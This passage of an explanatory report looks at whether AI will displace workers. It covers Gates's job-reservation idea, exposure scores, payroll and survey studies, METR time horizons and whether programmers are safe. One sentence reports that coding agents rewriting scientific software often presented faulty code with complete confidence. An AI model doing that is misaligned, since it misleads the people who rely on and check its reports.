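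Gates asks who would decide which work to reserve and by what criteria, and says he doesn't yet have the answers. He says elected officials, educators, health workers, local officials and community leaders should take part in a public and democratic process, and he doesn't want AI companies to lead it. This answers the complaint that a few billionaires would draw up the list, but it doesn't settle how a legislature should choose between, say, lorry drivers and bank clerks when both groups ask for protection.

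Countries might choose differently. Gates suggests that Japan, which is short of young carers, may welcome robots in elder care that another society would reject. That seems reasonable for care, which has to be provided locally. A nursery in Ohio won't lose customers to nurseries in Osaka that use robots, and no foreign company can take over an American jury's work.

Manufacturing is much more exposed to foreign competition. If one country reserves furniture-making for people and another lets robots do it, shops in the first country can import the cheaper furniture, and the protected workers may lose their jobs anyway. The government could block or tax the imports, but its citizens would then pay more for furniture. Gates asks what should happen to trade in such cases, but suggests only settling the question publicly as part of a wider plan. He also asks how to stop companies from breaking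 the rules at home. So temporary protection for factory workers, one of the main uses he has in mind for such rules, would be among the hardest to enforce.

Critics have told Gates that the tax is inefficient, because keeping a person in a job that a machine can do for half the price wastes resources that could go to something else. Gates accepts this point but thinks the critics ignore the wider value of work. He expects AI to bring so much innovation that society can "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". That is plausible for a modest tax or a short list of reserved jobs, but less plausible for the 40 percent version, which would keep machines out of a large part of the economy and so forgo much of the extra wealth that was supposed to pay for it.

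Gates also addresses whether people would still need jobs if a government let machines do the work, taxed the proceeds and paid everybody an income. He replies that employment gives people dignity and social connection as well as money. He cites research suggesting that factory closures in parts of the United States contributed to a rise in deaths from opioid overdoses. But the workers in those towns lost their wages along with their jobs, so the finding doesn't show how they would have fared with a secure income and no job.

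Gates's remark about the construction worker complicates the reply further. If a job in elder care would not fulfil the worker, then having a job is not in itself what he needs, and a protected job might not give him much dignity either if he knew a machine could do it better. Gates seems undecided about how much people should work. On *The Tonight Show* he wondered whether they should work only two or three days a week, and in the August essay he asks how an economy built on employment can function if many people work fewer hours.

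### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Gates acknowledges that many observers expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They reason that when a machine makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to produce. The tractor destroyed farm jobs, but it also made food cheaper and freed people to work in factories, shops and offices, including in jobs that few people in 1900 could have predicted.

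Gates answers that those new jobs needed human thought, which machines could not supply at the time. If AI can do the new work too, extra spending may create more work for AI and little for people. He told Axios, "I'd love to be convinced that I'm wrong," but he said he would stake his reputation on AI being very bad for the job market.

The economist Luis Garicano was more hopeful in a published interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He argued that the evidence so far showed AI complementing workers more than replacing them. The amount of translation work had not dropped, he said, though many people had expected AI to wipe it out. Some customer service agents had lost their jobs, but employers had rehired some of them for other work. He saw no big drop in the number of programmers either.

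The conversation seems to date from 2025, so it isn't evidence about what the models have learned to do since. But Gates and Garicano disagree less about the past than this suggests, because Gates told Klein about a year later that AI had still created more jobs than it had destroyed. They mainly disagree about how much work will still need people. Garicano expects "weak links" to hold AI back throughout the economy. For example, AI might invent many compounds to treat cancer, but each would still have to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. While such bottlenecks last, people will still have work running the trials and judging the results. Gates expects AI and robots to take on more of that work too, and if he is right, the weak links will protect fewer jobs each year.

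## How do researchers measure which jobs AI threatens?

Researchers use two main methods. They give each occupation an exposure score by rating whether AI could do its tasks or already does them, and they check whether employment has fallen in the occupations with high scores. Neither method can settle the disagreement between Gates and Garicano about the future, but both help in judging the list of four jobs. Programmers are on that list, yet they come first in one of the main exposure rankings. Researchers have found no widespread job losses so far, although one study based on American payroll records shows a growing shortfall in the employment of young workers in exposed jobs.

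### Exposure scores

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set out the scoring rule that many later studies use. The rule scores each task in an occupation by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do that by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators and the AI model GPT-4 both applied the rule. An occupation's score, known as β (beta), is the average of its task scores.

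The rule measures what is possible with AI. For example, it gives a score of 1 to authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. But in a March 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic researchers reported that they had not seen anyone use Claude for that task. Legal and technical obstacles can keep people from using AI for tasks it could do.

Anthropic therefore calculates a second score, "observed exposure", from records of how people use Claude. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database covering around 800 occupations. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. The task gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by how much working time they take. The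 two scores can be far apart. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, but observed use of Claude covers only 33 percent.

Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) also started from real use. In *Working with AI*, they sorted conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot by work activity, separating what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. If a shop manager asks how to fix a till, the manager's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI's task is to explain how. An occupation's "AI applicability score" depends on how many of its activities appear in the conversations, how often Copilot completes them, and how much of each activity it can handle. Copilot did best at communicating, explaining and writing.

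The 98 percent figure that LADbible reproduced for interpreters and translators covers only the first of those three ingredients. It means that nearly all of their activities appeared in Copilot conversations, but it doesn't measure how well Copilot did them. Copilot can also complete a request while doing only a small part of the whole activity. For example, it might fix every paragraph that a novelist pastes in and still contribute only a small part of the novel.

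### One job, three scores

This example uses an invented job, events coordinator at a small museum, with ten tasks and a 40-hour week. The ratings below are also invented, but they follow the β rule and a simplified version of Anthropic's.

| Task | Hours a week | β rating | How people use AI for it | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write invitations and publicity | 5 | 1 | Hand it over | 1 |
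| Answer email enquiries | 6 | 1 | Hand it over | 1 |
| Translate leaflets | 1 | 1 | Hand it over | 1 |
| Summarise visitors' feedback | 2 | 1 | Work on it together | 0.5 |
| Draft event budgets | 2 | 0.5 | Work on it together | 0.5 |
| Update the bookings database | 5 | 0.5 | Hardly ever | 0 |
| Schedule staff and speakers | 5 | 0.5 | Hardly ever | 0 |
| Set out chairs and displays | 4 | 0 | Not at all | 0 |
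| Welcome guests | 6 | 0 | Not at all | 0 |
| Deal with problems during events | 4 | 0 | Not at all | 0 |

Four tasks, which take 14 hours in total, have a β rating of 1. Three more, which take 12 hours in total, have a rating of 0.5. Weighted by time, β is (14 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 50 percent. For observed exposure, three tasks that take 12 hours in total get full weight and two that take 4 hours in total get half weight, which gives (12 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 35 percent. A journalist who just counted the tasks that AI could help with would get seven out of ten and might call the job 70 percent exposed.

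All three figures describe the same job and the same technology, but they change for different reasons. Suppose the museum connects Claude to its database and calendar, and the coordinator hands both of those tasks to it. Observed exposure then rises to 60 percent, although no AI model has improved. β stays at 50 percent until somebody rates the tasks again.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the most detailed employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month.

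They ranked occupations by β and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110. The economists report the difference as a 19 percent gap, because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. With data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

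Part of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them, so the gap doesn't mean that 19 percent were laid off. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The people most affected are probably graduates who can't get a first job in their field, and layoff counts don't include them.

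Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers as a comparison group. If customers had wanted less of what the exposed occupations produce, employers would have had reason to cut experienced staff too. But employment among workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Gates describes the same pattern in his August essay.

AI's effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use it. Using Anthropic's usage data, the Stanford economists found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, with no similar fall where users mostly work with it. One possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and new graduates have little of the latter.

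Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups when ChatGPT appeared. An 11 percent fall in employment among young workers in those two groups therefore amounts to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. A loss that small can easily go unnoticed in national figures.

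### Did AI cause the gap?

The Stanford economists do not claim that it did. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms postpone projects and hiring, which is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. Brookings, an American think tank, reviewed a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They concluded that interest rates fitted the timing better.

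Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed before the adjustment, and by 17.8 after it. The test isn't perfect, because the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is more convincing evidence.

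Another explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations, but the pandemic boom also affected exposed occupations outside technology. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the remaining 17 or so took exposed jobs below their relative level in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal can't explain.

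Remote work may also make employers less willing to take on beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. In the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduces the estimated fall only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate drops by half, to about 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it drops to 8 and is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, for example, the lower figures are probably closer to AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at the work graduates learn to do at university. In that case, allowing for education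 removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national trend, since it contains few small firms and too many people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell by only 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The gap is real among ADP's clients, but its national size and AI's share of it are much less certain.

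### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers who look at the whole workforce have mostly found stability. In a 2025 article for Brookings, researchers working with the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a Yale analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment.

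In its March study, Anthropic similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It estimated that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. It did find that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested a worry they quote from Gates's essay, that young people will enter "a workforce with fewer entry-level openings". They used a government household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they also counted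 people who want a job but don't meet the official definition of unemployment.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Stanford study. A graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst may wait tables or go back to university. She would be missing from the payroll count of young analysts, but the household survey would not record her as unemployed, even though she might be worse off.

A Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), examines AI more directly by looking at which firms use it. It compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported no use. It estimates each firm's employment trend before 2023 and measures how far employment later departed from it. By late 2025, employment at the firms using AI was about 11 percent below trend relative to the others. In the most exposed occupations it was about 25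 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

As in the Stanford data, the firms mainly hired fewer people rather than laying off staff. The whole decline came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, so the effect on total Danish employment was small. Bonin and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect either. A firm that has already decided to stay small may adopt AI as part of the same plan.

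Studies of hiring may miss changes in layoffs and pay. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through claims for unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and others of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, found slower growth in real wages in highly exposed occupations after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford economists found nearly the reverse, a large gap in employment and little difference in base pay, which is a good reason not to rely on any single study.

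### What the newest AI agents change

Much of this evidence reflects the effects of chatbots more than those of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The Danish firms, for example, began using AI in 2023, mostly to generate text and code. Anthropic's study of its own staff gives an early view of a company that uses agents heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. While agents spread, the share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring fell.

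Output per employee rose, and the limit became how much people could check. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and independence and less on technical expertise. This fits the Stanford finding about beginners, but Anthropic is an unusual employer that sells these agents, so other companies may not change in the same way or as quickly.

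In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users as part of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and more than a third thought it would be able to do most or nearly all of their work. The respondents were regular users, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, so their answers are a poor guide to the whole workforce.

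### Where the four jobs rank

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation in Anthropic's March study, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry workers score 67 percent. The list credited to Gates, by contrast, includes programmers among the jobs safe from AI.

Athletes and sports competitors, by contrast, are among the few occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks. That supports the headline, but the score is low because a language model can't play baseball, while Gates based his claim on what spectators want to watch.

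Energy experts have no score because "energy expert" isn't an occupation in O*NET. The phrase could cover an analyst who forecasts electricity prices and works mostly with text and numbers, or a technician who repairs power lines. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for power-line workers. Similarly, a language model could speed up much more of the work of a biologist who spends the week analysing data and writing papers than of one who collects samples in a swamp.

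Anthropic found no significant use of Claude for the tasks of about 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. Apart from professional sport, the jobs credited to Gates have little in common with these. The least exposed jobs are mostly physical and often poorly paid. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Someone who chose a career only for its low exposure score might therefore give up substantial income for protection that may not last.

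### What a score can't predict

As the dental receptionist and software firm examples showed, a high score doesn't necessarily mean displacement if the worker has other useful things to do or lower prices raise demand. Anthropic also cites a theory by the economists Gans and Goldfarb that AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job.

An earlier attempt to predict job losses shows why such scores should be read cautiously. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Official American forecasts show somewhat slower growth in occupations with high observed exposure, but the link is weak. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth over the decade to 2034 is only 0.6 points lower. There is no such link for β alone.

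Low scores can understate the threat to a job, because β and observed exposure cover language models but not robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots, while nursing and general repair work are not. Together, robots and language models could do or help with tasks that take up about 80 percent of working time. AI can also hurt low-scoring jobs indirectly. A bartender may lose customers if nearby offices close, or have to compete for shifts with former office workers.

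The scores for office work can go out of date quickly. Eloundou and colleagues based theirs on what language models could do in early 2023, and gave half marks to tasks that needed extra software. Some of that software now exists in the form of agents. In Anthropic's June report, the typical person writing a blog post in its chat products went back and forth with Claude 13 times, whereas the typical person writing one with Claude Code, its tool for agents, gave a single instruction. β counts both as the same task with the same speed-up, although the second leaves much less for a person to do. Usage data also go out of date quickly. The Economic Index report that Anthropic (2026) published in January described conversations from the previous November, before the release of its Opus 4.5 model.

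Physical work has been changing more slowly. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work that was previously beyond them. If that pace continued, the quarter of physical tasks they can't do now would shrink to about a fifth in ten years. Cost protects workers for longer, because robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices kept falling at their past rate, this share would take 40 years, most of a young mechanic's career, to reach 10 percent.

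## Are programmers safe?

Programmers aren't safe in the sense that the early press reports meant, because AI agents can now write, test and repair large programs. Experienced developers have a stronger claim to being safe than beginners. Employers still need people to decide what software should do, check it and take responsibility for it, and cheaper software could create more of that work. How well this protects developers depends on how much more software customers buy and how long the agents still need human help.

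### The case for safety

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Suppose a hotel orders a program to handle cancellations. Somebody has to ask whether a guest who can't travel because of a storm gets a refund, and what happens to a booking half paid for with a voucher. The manager may never have thought about either case. If nobody decides, an AI agent will pick the answers, and the hotel may find out only when a guest complains.

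Somebody also has to check the result, because a program can run without an error message and still charge the wrong people. If it leaks card numbers, customers and regulators will blame the hotel, not the AI, so the hotel will want a developer or supplier who can find out what went wrong and take responsibility for it.

Another argument is that AI could increase demand for software by making it cheaper. Software has always cost too much for many people who could use it. A plumbing firm with three employees might like a program built around how it schedules jobs, but it can't pay a developer for two months' work. If AI makes the program cheap enough, the firm becomes a customer. Gates still accepts a version of this argument, even though he changed his mind about AI's coding ability.

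The new work won't necessarily go to programmers, though. The hotel manager knows the refund rules better than any developer, and can now explain them to an agent in ordinary language. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using its coding agent, Codex, has grown 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold at organisations since August 2025. Those numbers started low, but OpenAI's non-technical staff now regularly use Codex to automate tasks, convert data and fix bugs. People are finding new uses for cheaper software, as the argument predicts, and some of those making it have never worked as programmers.

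### What AI agents can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached 27 hours, more than three working days, by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The paper also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

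The trend is more certain than the number of hours. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons to see how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

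Equal multiples on METR's scale don't always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The easier stretch ends at about 30 minutes, so it can't explain the rise since March 2025.

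Forecasters have also tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). One new model had more than doubled the best horizon, from about 5 hours to about 12, in two and a half months.

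METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives task times for somebody with little or no knowledge of the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. A developer who has worked on the same program for six years might finish a 27-hour task in a morning. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace any developer for 27 hours, and it is more worrying for the new employee than for the experienced developer.

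Programming is also one of the easier kinds of office work to train AI to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works well for code, which a computer can run and test, and less well for tasks where success is vague or takes years to confirm. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics for this reason. This evidence suggests that programming is relatively easy to automate, whereas the press reports treated it as unusually hard.

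### How agents do on real work

Agents are less reliable on the jobs that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months.

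The averages hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users, which is much closer to what the public thinks of as programming. Agents also tended to need help with longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that, over a six-month period, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

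The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine the most dramatic forecasts. METR's headline figure is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, but an employer may want a success rate of 80 percent or more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80 percent, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. As Faisal reported, Naam put those real-world horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Part of the gap may arise because employees sometimes request things that are badly defined or impossible, which a human might also fail at. But such requests are common in real workplaces, so Naam's figures are probably a better guide than METR's to what work an employer can leave to AI unsupervised today.

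Two other tests applied the standards of people who would use the work. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an AI-written change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An agent whose changes a maintainer would reject half the time still needs a competent person to check them. But one developer can check several agents, and in October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four running at once at their daily peak, on average.

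### Two large rewrites

In 2026 two engineering projects showed how little human labour a big job can require. One was the rewriting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described how one engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. To read that much code in that time, the engineer would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day, so the supervision must have relied heavily on automatic tests.

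GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), an article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that this took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with help from a team, and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A team of five working for one year would have used 60 months of labour. Even if colleagues' help tripled the engineer's three and a half months, the total would be about 10.5 months, less than a fifth as much.

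Rewrites suit AI especially well because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Nobody has to work out the hotel's refund policy again, and the engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the output. A new product has no earlier version to check against. These projects are therefore good evidence of how fast AI can write code to a clear specification, but they provide little evidence about whether it can decide what to build.

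Scientific software shows what can go wrong when the answer is harder to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* described a rewrite of a genetics tool that cut one calculation from 1,610 seconds to 27. Across several such projects, the agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. They often presented faulty code with complete confidence, so a laboratory that used them still needed someone who knew enough biology to catch the errors.

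### From code to finished software

Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers now produce much more code, but the number of finished products hasn't grown nearly as much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. They doubled their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The share of changes that the firm later reversed didn't rise, so the extra speed doesn't seem to have caused many more obvious mistakes.

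That is a good result for the firm, but pull requests are a poor measure of value. A developer whose boss wants twice as many can split one large change into two small ones. A change can also stay in the code because it is harmless, even if it isn't very useful.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The business school MIT Sloan reported the findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

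Such a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent agreeing what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and fixing what they dislike. An increase of 180 percent means 2.8 times as much code in the same time, so the 36 hours fall to about 13. The release then takes 77 hours, and the team can produce 30 percent more releases. If AI wrote the code instantly, the release would still take 64 hours, and the team could produce at most 56 percent more releases.

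The 36 hours are invented to fit the result, but they show why the rest of the job matters so much. Review is particularly hard to speed up, since more code means more to read. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised their agents' research judgment. These limits protect developers only while the remaining 64 hours need people. Agents can already run tests and investigate failures, and each hour they take over raises the ceiling on productivity gains.

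### Would cheaper software create enough work?

The elasticity of demand determines whether extra orders make up for the time AI saves. Suppose AI doubles programmers' productivity and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price of software halves. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^*e*. Each program needs half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e* − 1).

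| Elasticity (*e*) | Software sold, compared with before | Programmers employed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 time (no change) |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

A country with 100,000 programmers would end up with about 71,000 in the first case and 141,000 in the last. The two cases differ only in how customers respond to the price.

The evidence so far doesn't show how elastic demand for software is. The weak growth in downloads suggests that people don't want many more apps just because developers make more of them. But much of the world's software, like the plumbing firm's scheduling program, runs inside companies and never appears in an app store, and demand for that may be much stronger.

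The size of the productivity gain also matters. If AI lets programmers finish only 30 percent more software, as the figure for releases suggests, employment would change by a factor of 1.3^(*e* − 1). That gives 0.88 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.14 at 1.5, a much smaller change in either direction. Better models could quickly increase the gain, though. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. On this single task, those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

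The calculation also wrongly assumes that AI is free. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest bills at $23,000. Suppose a program once cost $10,000, all of it labour. AI halves the labour to $5,000 but adds $1,000 in fees, so the price falls only to $6,000. At an elasticity of 1, customers buy 1.67 times as many programs, each needing half the labour, and employment falls by a sixth instead of staying the same.

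The argument fails once AI needs no human for the task. Suppose a program used to need ten days of work, eight for writing code and two for deciding what it should do and checking it. If AI takes over the eight days, customers must buy five times as many programs to keep the same number of people employed. If it also takes over one of the other two days, they must buy ten times as many. If it takes over the last day, no number of orders is enough. Demand doesn't grow without limit, because somebody has to pay for the computing and so the price can't fall to zero.

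### Junior and senior developers

Beginners have done much worse than experienced developers so far. The 2025 version of the Stanford payroll study found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had kept growing.

Vacancy figures suggest the same. The job site Indeed reported that it had 36 percent fewer American technology vacancies in July 2025 than in early 2020. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2025, the share of these advertisements asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37 to 42 percent. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of the drop in vacancies. They probably also explain some of the shift towards experience, because employers with many applicants can ask for more.

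These figures for developers predate the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's software, so they can't show how the newest agents have affected hiring. If anything, they show how much the market for beginners had weakened when AI was far less capable.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also distinguishes between two occupations that the headlines lump together. It uses "computer programmer" mainly for people who write and test code, and "software developer" for those who design the software. In projections from 2025, it expected employment of programmers to fall by 6 percent between 2024 and 2034, and employment of developers and software testers, a group more than ten times as large, to grow by about 15 percent. Programmers, as the Bureau defines them, were already in decline when the headline called them safe.

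AI affects beginners more because of the way teams divide the work. A junior developer typically gets small, clearly described tasks, such as fixing a known bug or adding a button, and a senior colleague checks the result. An AI agent needs the same kind of tasks and checking, so a senior developer can give it work that once went to the junior. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many teams already see agents as a substitute for some of their colleagues.

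A company that stops hiring beginners in 2026 may struggle to find developers with ten years' experience in 2036, because developers learn to judge code partly by writing bad code and having to fix it. Each company can hope that another one will do the training, so the shortage could develop even if every manager sees it coming. It would help established developers, who would face fewer competitors.

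### Which programmers are safe, and for how long?

The claim holds best for experienced developers who understand a particular business, decide what its software should do and take responsibility for the result. Their safety depends on demand for their work, because they can't count on people preferring a human to a machine, as baseball players can.

Even the experienced developers' advantage in judgment is shrinking. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, a task whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reported that METR rated the best recent model "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. OpenAI researchers looked at a sample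 of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

If METR's horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Agents would still fail half of the tasks that long, and progress on messy real work may be slower. A 60-year-old developer who knows a bank's payment system thoroughly has a fair chance of working until retirement. A student who starts a computing degree in 2026 will look for a first job around 2030, and would be unwise to assume that employers will still want beginners to write code.

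## Are biologists and energy experts safe?

Both jobs look safer than junior programming for now because much of the work is physical. Fast-growing demand for electricity also helps energy experts. Journalists gave other reasons, apparently not based on anything Gates said, writing that biology needs creativity that AI lacks and that energy is too complex to automate fully. But AI systems have since proposed and interpreted biological experiments, and power companies use AI partly because their networks are so complex.

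### AI that designs experiments

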